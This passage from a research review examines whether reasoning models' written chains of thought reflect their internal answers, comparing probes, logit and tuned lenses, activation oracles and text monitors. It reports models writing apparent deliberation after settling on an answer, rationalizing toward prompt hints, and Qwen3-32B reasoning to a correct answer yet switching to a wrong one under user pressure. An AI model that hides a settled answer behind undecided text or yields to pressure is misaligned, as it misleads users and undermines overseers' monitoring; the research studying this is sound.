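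Good calibration makes the probe useful for stopping a model early. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. But calibration describes averages, and a single confident reading can still change, as it did in the Python example.

Probes are usually less accurate when applied to new questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek-R1 probe scored 67.77% and the gpt-oss-120b probe 50.74%. Some of that drop must be because the questions are harder and the model itself settles on an answer later. Boppana and colleagues report that further training on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001, which had been too low for a new probe to learn anything, so more training at a higher rate might still help.

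Forced answering is a useful check on a finished probe. When the two disagreed at the start of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the forced answer matched the model's final choice more often than the probe did. In gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better. Either the DeepSeek-R1 probe missed some of the available information, or the model worked out more during the extra passes that a forced answer requires. A low probe reading is therefore not enough to show that the model had no answer yet.

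### Predicting the stage instead of the answer

A probe with four outputs suits a question with four options, but most mathematics problems have no fixed list of possible answers. Scalena and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict the stage of the reasoning: no guess, mid-guess or final guess. They labelled the stages using the forced answers described in the previous section.

The probe takes the activation of the last token in each sentence. For sentence i, it first pools over a window of recent sentences with an attention formula like the one above, which gives a summary cᵢ. It then combines this with the current sentence's own activation:

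zᵢ = ReLU([cᵢ ; U hᵢ])

stage probabilities = softmax(Wₒ zᵢ)

U and Wₒ are learned weights, the semicolon joins two lists into one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU means the probe isn't strictly linear, although the paper describes the stages as "linearly decodable".

Scalena and colleagues trained it on half of the MATH-500 traces, divided by question. When it predicted "final guess" for two sentences in a row, they counted this as a detection of the commitment boundary. These are the results on other MATH-500 questions:

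| Model | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% of the trace |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% of the trace |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% of the trace |

The probe rarely fired too early in the first two models, but it was often late. The paper reports a headline detection rate of 98% for Qwen3-14B and describes detection as firing within two steps of the boundary. That is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 19% of the trace, and the 98% seems to include much later detections. The Gemma results are also uncertain, because the main results give a detection rate of 62%, while an appendix gives 95% and no misses for what appears to be the same probe.

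A probe trained on mathematics also worked on logic puzzles and multiple-choice science, which suggests it had learned more than what a finished calculation looks like. But it fired early in up to 21% of traces on some of the new sets, and stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's signal lowered its accuracy on the logic puzzles from 97% to 86%.

This probe avoids the repeated runs of forced answering, but if forced answering places the boundary wrongly, the probe learns the same error. It was trained only on traces in which reasoning had helped, so its accuracy on questions that the model can answer at once is unknown. It predicts only the stage, so an experimenter still needs a forced answer or another probe to find out which answer the model has settled on.

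### Where in the trace to read

A probe applied at the last token before the reasoning begins shows what the model has taken from the question alone. The model has written nothing yet, so the probe can't be detecting the answer in the model's own text, though it may still be detecting clues in the question. Probing during the reasoning can show when the answer becomes available, but the probe has to work across very different contexts. At the end of the reasoning, a probe is almost sure to succeed, because the text has usually stated the answer by then.

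In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) took readings at all of these positions. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a synthetic group conversation and had it decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at about 13% of the points in their data, so a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate. They therefore used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "speak" case gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen "silent" case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

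Before the reasoning began, a linear probe on a single token scored 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end.

Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late, and two other results support this. When they fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 before the answer. So the method can find a decision at that position when there is one. Without reasoning or fine-tuning, the model chose to speak at nearly every point, including 98.9% of those where it should have stayed silent, so it seems to need the reasoning to tell when to speak and when to stay silent.

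The flat values in the middle are harder to interpret because the probe may have missed a decision that was present. In the middle of a DeepSeek-R1 trace, a single-token probe could also barely read the answer, while an attention probe could read it. An attention probe on Qwen3-8B at the same points would show whether the decision was really missing. The high value at the end may only reflect that the model had already written its decision down. Mendi and Bent give this warning about their probe for the reason for speaking, but it applies equally to the decision. They also took no readings between 75% and the end, and the analysis used only 196 examples.

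Most of their analysis used three-line conversations. A probe trained on these performed near chance on full conversations. A new probe for full conversations found a modest signal before the reasoning began, and the words alone did not explain that signal. The timing of the decision may therefore depend on the kind of input, even for the same model and task.

On most of the other tasks they tried, Cox and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC above 0.9 with single-token probes applied before the reasoning. Their work is more important for the question of whether a reading reflects a decision.

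### Arithmetic with known intermediate values

In most traces, nobody knows what the model should have computed by a given point. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, avoided this difficulty by using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where every intermediate value is a known single digit. They tested nine open-weight models, none of them trained to reason at length. Three worked examples in each prompt showed the model how to set out its steps, so all responses to one type of problem had the same layout.

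The fixed layout let them train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, so no probe had to work across different contexts, unlike the one that failed on DeepSeek-R1. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and counted a value as available from the first position where a probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy did not pass this threshold before the reasoning began for any value that required a calculation. For B in the example, which needs only one sum, the best accuracy was 50.5% before the reasoning and 100% during it. Accuracy generally rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers as they write and that the written steps are faithful.

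Their earlier version of the study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, came to a different conclusion about simple sums. According to that version, the models had already solved them before the reasoning started. The best accuracies before the reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B changed as follows:

| Value | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one calculation | 99.7% | 50.5% |
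| A, which needs two | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C in a longer problem, which the answer does not need | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The 2026 version describes a new rule that an expression such as "1 + 2" cannot appear in both training and test problems. The rule probably explains most of the change. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so without the rule, 10,000 training problems would include nearly all of them many times. A probe could then learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5, even if the model had only stored the two digits and the plus sign.

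The 50.5% for B is still well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the activations contained some information about the value. That information could have been a partly finished sum or only the numbers that go into it. Testing a probe on unseen questions may not be enough. If a short piece of the question determines the answer, that piece also has to be new in the test set.

### Using the model's own output layer

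The logit lens needs no training at all. A model normally makes its prediction by passing the activation of the top layer through an output matrix, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same step to a lower layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen token and layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W_U is the output matrix. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter compares the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". Each reading takes one matrix multiplication, so it is easy to take one at every layer.

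The lens shows which *next token* a layer favours, which is often not the answer. In the middle of a sentence, the next token may be "the" or a comma, whichever answer the model has reached. The lens is therefore most useful where the answer has to come next, such as at the end of a forced-answer suffix. There it can show at which layer the answer appears, although the suffix interrupts the reasoning, as it does in ordinary forced answering.

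The lens also assumes that lower layers represent information in the same way as the top one. When they do not, it produces nonsense even if the information is present. For example, the forum post on Gemma-3-27B applied the output matrix to the directions its probes had learned, to see which words they corresponded to. One of the words most strongly associated with option B was "second", which makes sense because B was the second of the two options. But this word appeared only in layers above those where the probes worked best. In those best layers, the closest words seemed random.

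The tuned lens tests whether such a mismatch is the problem. It adds a small correction for each layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(A h + c))

An experimenter trains the matrix A and the constants c on ordinary text so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's prediction from the top layer. This requires no labelled answers, but it does require a separate correction for every layer of every model. If the tuned lens finds the answer at a layer where the logit lens finds nothing, the layer probably held the information in a different form. However, because the correction is trained to match the final prediction, it may show an answer that the later layers are likely to compute but have not yet computed.

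Patchscopes is a further check that uses the rest of the model to interpret an activation. The experimenter copies the activation into a separate run of the model, where it replaces the activation of a placeholder word, and lets the model continue. The new prompt might contain a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x →", with the copied activation at x, so that the model tends to name whatever the activation represents. Each reading takes another short run. The result depends on the prompt and on which layers the activation is copied from and to. The model may also complete some of the computation during the new run, so an answer that appears this way may not have existed at the original position.

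All three methods are better suited to an answer that fits in one token, such as a letter, than to a long expression.

### Asking a second language model

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The experimenter inserts recorded activations into the oracle's computation and asks a question in plain English. Training an oracle takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once, over many different tasks, and they have released oracles for several open models. Each reading then takes about as much compute as a short chatbot reply and requires no labelled traces.

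*Committed Before Reasoning*, by Heejin Jo, tested one of these oracles on a simple question. A user who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B 210 times, with and without written reasoning and with five system prompts. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6 runs, so 95% of its clear recommendations were wrong.

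Stating in the prompt that the car was in the user's driveway did not solve the problem. When the prompt required a fixed answer format with a slot for the action, every run ended in "walk". Nine of the ten correct answers came after written reasoning, but the model was usually wrong even when it reasoned in writing first. In one trace, it briefly considered where the car might be parked, then compared walking speed, weather and effort.

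Jo selected 22 runs for the activation test, 16 in which the model recommended "walk" and 6 in which it recommended "drive". The oracle received activations from layer 18 of 36, taken at several points before the recommendation and at the recommendation itself. The recommendation served as a positive control, because the model had just written its answer there and a working oracle should have been able to identify it.

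At first it mostly failed, and the wording of the question made the difference. With the same activations from the 16 "walk" runs, the results were:

| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Jo suggests that the oracle's training had included many questions with two possible answers and few open requests to predict an answer. Whatever the explanation, an oracle may miss an answer because of how the question is worded, so each new wording needs its own positive control. Even with the best wording, the oracle missed the answer in 5 of the 16 cases where the text already contained it.

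When asked to choose between two options, the oracle gives an answer even if the activations have nothing to do with the question. To measure this, Jo gave it activations from eight unrelated prompts on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "walk" in 4 of 23 usable readings (17%) and "drive" in the rest. With activations from the car-wash runs, taken just before the model gave its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases (68%). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0007).

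Jo also checked whether the oracle was only picking up the word "walk" from nearby text. Eight of the readings came from short passages that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" in five of them. When only one of the two words appeared in the wider surrounding text, the oracle tended to answer with that word. Both words appeared in most cases, and in those "walk" was the more common answer. But for the 16 "walk" runs alone, the comparison with unrelated prompts was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

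The oracle also answered "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs where the model was about to say "drive", which is the hardest result to explain. Jo thinks walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. That is possible, but the readings came from immediately before the recommendation, when the model should have been close to saying "drive". The oracle may instead have been responding to the subject of the question, since a short distance suggests walking. Unrelated prompts about recipes cannot control for that.

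The readings over time are also inconclusive. In the "walk" runs, the number of "walk" readings rose from 6 of 16 at the start of the response to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Jo calls the activation results preliminary because they come from one model, one question, one layer and few runs. A better control would keep the subject but change the right answer, for example by asking about a car wash 10 kilometres away. If the oracle still answered "walk" when the model consistently said "drive", it would not be reading the model's answer.

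## Measuring the gap between the internal answer and the text

To call reasoning performative, an experimenter needs more than a confident probe reading. They also need to know which answer the text has revealed by each step, and a way to score the difference between the two. In the "New World Order" trace, the probe favoured option B before the model had written anything, but this would be unremarkable if the model's first sentence had been "The answer is B".

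### What the text has disclosed

Boppana and colleagues used a text monitor, a second language model that reads only the written reasoning. At each step, they gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash the question, the four options and the trace so far. They instructed it to name the option that the reasoning model would most likely end up choosing, or to reply "N/A" if in doubt, without solving the question itself. Phrases such as "so this seems correct" counted as favouring an option, but merely going through it did not.

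Without the "N/A" option, a capable monitor would often name the right answer from its own knowledge, making it look as if the text had revealed the answer when it hadn't. The option reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the monitor still sees the question. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gave its monitor only the trace and the list of valid letters.

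Letting the monitor abstain also makes the comparison less even. A probe must always choose an option, so it gets about a quarter of the answers right by chance. A monitor that abstains loses this chance accuracy if "N/A" is scored as wrong. A cautious monitor may also abstain when an ordinary reader would notice that the text leans toward one option. Both effects make the text look less informative than it is, so it would be worth reporting how often the monitor abstained and repeating the test with a prompt that encourages it to abstain less.

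Another option is to train a text classifier on the same labels as the probe. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for a different question, whether the reasoning will succeed. It reports that a probe on the first step's activations has an AUROC 0.197 higher than a classifier given the words of that step. Using the same labels makes the comparison fairer, but the text classifier works from word frequencies and can't detect whether a calculation is wrong, so a better reader might close part of the gap.

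Li and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a program checks whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. The search takes almost no compute and can't solve the question itself, but it also can't distinguish between mentioning an answer and endorsing it. The sentence "it can't be 72" contains 72, and a model that begins by listing the options will mention the correct one almost immediately. Once the answer has appeared, the search counts it as disclosed for the rest of the trace, even if the model later rejects it. The search can also miss an answer in an unexpected form, such as "six dozen". On multiple-choice questions, it will tend to report disclosure too early, whereas a cautious monitor will tend to report it too late.

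### Comparing slopes

Boppana and colleagues score a whole set of traces at once. They divide each trace into 20 equal parts and measure how often the probe and the monitor name the model's own final answer at each position. They then fit a smooth quadratic curve to each method's accuracy and compare the slopes:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

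Suppose that probe accuracy rises by 0.12 over the trace, from 0.85 to 0.97, while monitor accuracy rises by 0.52, from 0.45 to 0.97. If position runs from 0 to 1 and the monitor's curve is steeper throughout, the rate is the difference between these gains, 0.40. Most of the information the monitor gets as the text goes on was already available from the activations at the start. If both methods improved at the same pace, the rate would be 0.

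These are the results, with forced answering as a second way to get the model's current answer:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning on the easier questions in MMLU-Redux, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The probe's lower accuracy on unfamiliar questions can't explain this large difference, because forced answering involves no training and shows it too.

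The difference between hard and easy questions is much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the hard questions is still more than half its rate on the easy ones. Its traces also have fewer steps, which makes the slopes noisier. So the claim that models reason more genuinely on hard questions has good support for the other model but only moderate support for gpt-oss-120b.

The rate mostly measures how much the gap closes, so it would be 0 if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. It uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show which method was ahead. It also can't show whether a particular trace was performative, because the curves are averages. The accuracy curves are more informative, especially the gap between them at the start.

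Boppana and colleagues explain the pattern using the philosopher Paul Grice's view of conversation as cooperative, in which good speakers say what is true and relevant in no more words than necessary. Training on final answers encourages truth and relevance more than brevity, which would fit traces that stay on topic and contain few falsehoods but don't show when the model settled on its answer.

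### Scoring each step

Li and colleagues compare the two readings within each trace. At the end of every step, they use the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and count the answer as internally present if this probability is above 0.3. The string search shows whether the text has stated the answer. *Belief-CoT Agreement* is the share of steps where the two match:

agreement = (steps where both are "yes" + steps where both are "no") / all steps

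The *convergence timing gap* is the number of steps by which the internal answer comes before the written one. A positive gap means the internal answer came first.

The invented six-step trace from earlier illustrates this. Suppose its final answer, 72, is correct, the lens gives the same probabilities as forced answering did, and 72 first appears in the text at step 5.

| Step | Lens probability | Above 0.3? | Stated in the text? | Match? |
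|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.88 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0.90 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.93 | yes | yes | yes |

Agreement is 4/6, or about 67%, and the timing gap is 5 − 3 = 2 steps.

Li and colleagues also sort mismatches into five types, each with its own detector:

| Type | What the detector looks for | In the invented trace |
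|---|---|---|
| Premature convergence | The internal answer comes at least two steps before the written one | Yes, the gap is 2 |
| Contradictory states | The lens and the text label disagree at high confidence | Steps 3 and 4 |
| Hidden reasoning | The lens probability changes a lot while the text label stays the same | Step 3 |
| Confabulated steps | The two disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02 | None, but step 4 only just misses with a change of 0.02 |
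| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without an explicit revision | Probably steps 3 and 4 |

About four of the five labels fit this trace, although its only fault is that the answer appears two steps late. Some of the labels' names also imply more than their definitions do. A step can be labelled "contradictory" just because the text hasn't reached the answer yet, even if the step contains no contradiction. Li and colleagues say that "confabulated" describes a timing pattern and doesn't imply that the step has no function.

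### What the step scores show

Li and colleagues applied these scores to nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven question sets covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. Average agreement was 61.9%. The detectors found 168,302 mismatch events, of which 58.0% were confabulated steps, 19.9% hidden reasoning, 15.5% contradictory states, 5.2% silent error correction and 1.4% premature convergence. They conclude that mismatches typically occur after the answer has stabilised, while the model continues to write text that reads as deliberation.

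Agreement varied much more between question sets than between models. Averaged over the nine models, it was about 27% on ProsQA, a planning task about paths through a graph, and about 78% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond result seems to support the finding that models reason more genuinely on hard science questions.

But agreement is measured against the correct answer rather than the model's own, and steps where neither the lens nor the text has the correct answer count as agreement. A model that never finds the correct answer and never writes it down therefore gets a perfect score. In a separate test on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, Llama 3.1 8B got none right, yet its agreement on that benchmark was 78%. Much of that must come from steps where the correct answer was absent from both. Such steps probably aren't the main source of agreement everywhere, since agreement was higher on correctly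 answered questions in the two models for which Li and colleagues report the comparison. Still, the score can't be used to detect a model that settles early on a wrong answer but writes as if it were undecided.

On MMLU-Pro, which has general-knowledge questions with up to ten options, four models had agreement between 89% and 92%, and the other five had between 12% and 26%. Neither size nor family explains the split, since the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 are in the high group and the 14B version is in the low one. The split seems more likely to come from how the models write or format their answers than from how they reason.

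The timing gap on MMLU-Pro was also negative, which by Li and colleagues' definition means that the answer appeared in the text first. This doesn't fit their interpretation that models retrieve an answer and then write support for it. The search may have found the correct option while the model was going through the list.

This affects the 58.0% figure too. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the probability is nearly constant, but the probability can be constant at a low value. If the text mentions the correct option early and the lens never reaches 0.3, every later step can count as confabulated, even though the lens never detected a settled answer. This probably happened with Gemma 3 27B, whose output layer compresses probabilities. The lens was never two steps ahead of the text in any of its traces, yet all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated.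 The share is still 56.5% without this model, but the problem also affects other models. Across all models, an estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. In these traces, the internal answer was at most one step ahead, the text was ahead, or one of the two never appeared. Only some of these traces can contain a settled answer behind undecided text.

A smaller sample of 314 traces with 1,704 confabulated steps fits that description better. The lens gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85, and the committed answer never changed during those steps. Li and colleagues see this as evidence against the objection that the model might be checking its work. But they had selected the steps for nearly constant probability, so the stability largely follows from that selection. A check that confirms the answer would also leave the probability unchanged.

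Another reason to doubt the lens's results is its focus on the next token. In one mathematics trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. At the next step, the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. Li and colleagues present this as hidden reasoning, although the number was in the text before the lens detected it. They acknowledge that the lens may detect the answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also distinguishes when an answer becomes readable from what is readable at a fixed position.

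Li and colleagues also report that written reasoning helps accuracy most where agreement is lowest (r = −0.42). This correlation depends on ProsQA, which the models could hardly solve without reasoning but solved more than 94% of the time with it. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09. It would be surprising if the models had their answers early in the task that most required written reasoning. ProsQA's answers are invented words such as "wumpus" and "impus", which share fragments, so a high probability for one fragment may not always identify the answer.

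The published averages also contain an unresolved discrepancy. For eight of the nine models, average agreement is about 55.6% in a check of different thresholds, but 62.7% in the main results. The comparison between tasks probably matters more than the overall figure of 61.9%.

### Cutting and replacing the later text

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models needed the confabulated steps. They selected 2,088 traces in which only that detector had fired strongly, cut each at the confabulated step with the highest lens probability, and asked the model for an answer. Accuracy after these cuts was 2.8 percentage points higher than after cuts one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after cuts at random steps.

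The 7.8 points overstate the advantage of the chosen step, because a random cut can fall before the model has worked out the answer, while the chosen step is by design one where the correct answer already has a high probability. Comparing the chosen step with nearby steps is fairer, and the result depends on the task. The advantage was about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles, 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, and essentially zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, a test of formal deduction, cutting at the chosen step seemed to hurt, though this could be chance. On tasks with more computation, the model may still be working something out at these steps.

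A second test kept the whole trace but replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. PrOntoQA was again an exception, with a loss of 8.8 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the words of these steps. However, replacing *any* single step did little damage, perhaps because the rest of the trace still contained the answer. Garcia found that small Qwen models solved only 1.5% of a set of grade-school problems without reasoning, so they did need to write out their reasoning. Yet the same models tend to follow the stated answer when given a finished solution. Replacing text in a finished trace therefore shows what a model needs when reading the trace, which may be less than it needed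 when writing it.

### When second thoughts are real

Boppana and colleagues tested whether performative reasoning is pure imitation. If it were, a model would write "wait" and "let me reconsider" as often when its answer was settled as when it wasn't. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to mark three kinds of inflection point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They counted a trace as high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. Of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 met this condition.

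High-confidence traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. So inflection points are about half as frequent when the probe suggests that the answer is settled, which is evidence that many of them reflect real uncertainty.

But these rates don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading. Many still occur in traces where the reading stays steady. The word "wait" in a trace is only weak evidence that the model was unsure. This fits the earlier finding by Scalena and colleagues that sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" are about as common after the commitment point as before it.

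If second thoughts reflect changes in the internal answer, they should also occur close to those changes. Boppana and colleagues looked for a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's top answer from one step to the next, and for an inflection point within ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a change as in stretches without one. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond.

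For gpt-oss-120b, the paper's main text and appendix conflict. According to the main text, inflection points seem to come before the shifts on both sets of questions, which would suggest that writing the doubt down helps change the answer. The appendix reports that on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, and that GPQA-Diamond showed the opposite trend. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window and of the shift. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the timing follows no simple rule. The Python trace, where the text and the probe changed together, is therefore an illustration rather than the typical case.

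### Stopping the model early

If later text doesn't affect the answer, it should be possible to leave it out. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence and taking the probe's top option as the answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% and saved 50%. Boppana and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30% "with similar accuracy". These must refer to other thresholds, so a saving is only meaningful alongside its threshold and loss of accuracy.

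On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 can skip half of the text even though the slope measure found almost no performative reasoning there. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Early exit finds text that comes after the answer is available, whether or not the text has disclosed it. If a model openly states its answer halfway through and then checks it, early exit can cut much of the text even though there is no gap between probe and monitor. Token savings alone are therefore not evidence that a model conceals a settled answer.

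The 3% loss also matters more for some purposes than others. If a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, keeping 97% of its accuracy means it gets about three more wrong.

### Reasoning towards a hint

Researchers can also use a text monitor to infer why a model gave an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared probes with a text monitor for this purpose. They asked three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking the supposedly correct choice. They called a model's reasoning *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, and *aligned* if it would have chosen that option without the hint.

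A keyword filter removed traces that explicitly mentioned the expert's suggestion or the tag. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the full trace, the final answer and a description of the hint, and classified whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe given only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor at telling motivated from aligned cases. A probe given activations from the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, though by less for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models.

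It was harder to predict motivated reasoning in advance, without knowing whether the model would follow the hint. Average AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which is clearly better than chance, but a system that acted on these predictions would raise many false alarms or miss many cases.

The comparison favours the probes because they learned from up to several thousand questions with known outcomes, while the monitor was a small, cheap model with only written instructions. The probes may also partly detect how plausible the hinted option looks to the model, without detecting the hint's influence. That option is usually plausible in aligned cases, where the model would have chosen it anyway, and often wrong in motivated cases, where the model switches to it. Comparing aligned and motivated cases in which the hinted option is equally likely to be correct would help to test this.

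*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Whether monitors that read the trace could match a probe depended on both the task and the monitor. On mathematics, for example, they could match it when reliance on a hint showed up as a mismatch in the written work. A monitor's failure in one study therefore doesn't establish that the text lacks the information.

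Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested where in the trace a probe could identify the hinted option. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an expert's suggestion, a probe at one middle layer was 99% accurate at the start, fell to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The drop may only mean that a single token in the middle doesn't carry the hint, as with the single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1. Probes could also often identify the hinted option at the end when the model had not followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

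### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

In the examples so far, the model reached its answer internally before the text stated it. Li, Krishnan and Padman studied a different mismatch, in which the text reaches the correct answer but the model then gives another. They asked Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and it chose the correct option, C. When a user then asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the question again and concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but answered D in its reply.

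The test consists of a question followed by eight rounds of pressure, such as doubt, appeals to experts or a suggested wrong answer, with no new evidence. When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the right answer in about half the cases. With reasoning turned off, the text supported the right answer in only 13–15% of such switches.

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning causes this mismatch, but the effect looks smaller in the counts than in the percentages. On one set of 700 general-knowledge questions, the model switched to a wrong answer 67 times with reasoning and 179 times without. The text still reached the correct answer in about 34 of the 67 cases and 23 of the 179. The mismatch was therefore somewhat more common with reasoning, but most of the rise in its percentage comes from reasoning preventing other switches to a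 wrong answer, which fell from about 156 to 33.

The monitor that read the traces seems reliable. When GPT-4o independently judged 100 of the mismatched traces, it found the same answer as the monitor in 86, no clear answer in 13, and a different answer in one. Results for other models are less certain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar or stronger effect, but with only 14 and 17 switches on the two sets of questions. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning as part of its ordinary reply, showed a much weaker effect, with 21 and 9 switches.

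Li, Krishnan and Padman also looked at the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was still the most likely one, with an average probability of 0.82 across all such cases. They suggest that the model's attention to the user's suggested letter overrides the conclusion late in the process. Chance may also play a part. If the model sampled its answers, it would sometimes write a less likely letter, and selecting only the wrong answers would collect those cases. Generating the answer several times from the same trace would show how much of the effect is random.

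A comparison of internal readings and text should therefore also record the model's final answer. In the tonsil example, a text monitor would report C, and a forced answer would probably also be C. Belief-CoT Agreement could give the trace a perfect score because it tracks only the correct answer and does not take into account the answer the user received.

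## Testing whether the reading reflects a decision

A probe that predicts a model's final answer has found something in the activations that correlates with that answer, but not necessarily a decision. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and just before it writes one, the activations must contain what the network needs to produce that name, so a probe could score well by detecting the next word. It could also detect the model's default option, as the oracle may have done when it answered "walk" just before the model recommended driving. Or the probe could have memorised chance patterns in its own training data.

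### Two targets at one position

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, by Han, Kim and Jeon, describes a way to separate information about the next word from information about the final answer. Two probes receive the same activations, taken when the model is about to name an option that it will later reject. One probe predicts the option that the model names next, and the other predicts the option that it finally chooses. A signal that only concerns the next word will help predict the next mention but not the final answer.

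The main test used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, only one of them correct. Each candidate appeared once, in the same role and at a random place, so its position did not reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles after writing out its reasoning, compared with 18% expected from guessing. Its built-in thinking mode was off, so the reasoning was ordinary text requested in the prompt.

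Han and colleagues kept the correct traces and looked in each for the first wrong candidate that the model named before it had named the right one. In 353 traces they found such a mention and took the activation of the token just before it. The probe scores candidate k as follows:

scoreₖ = (U x) · (V aₖ)

Here x is the activation, and aₖ is the model's own representation of the candidate. The learned matrices U and V reduce each to four numbers, so the probe has only about 20,000 weights. Each target has its own probe of this design, tested only on puzzles that were not in its training data.

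The targets need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing finds the final answer 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, because of how the experimenters chose the positions, so a probe that has merely learned to avoid the right one already scores 1/(K − 1). The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own baseline:

emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

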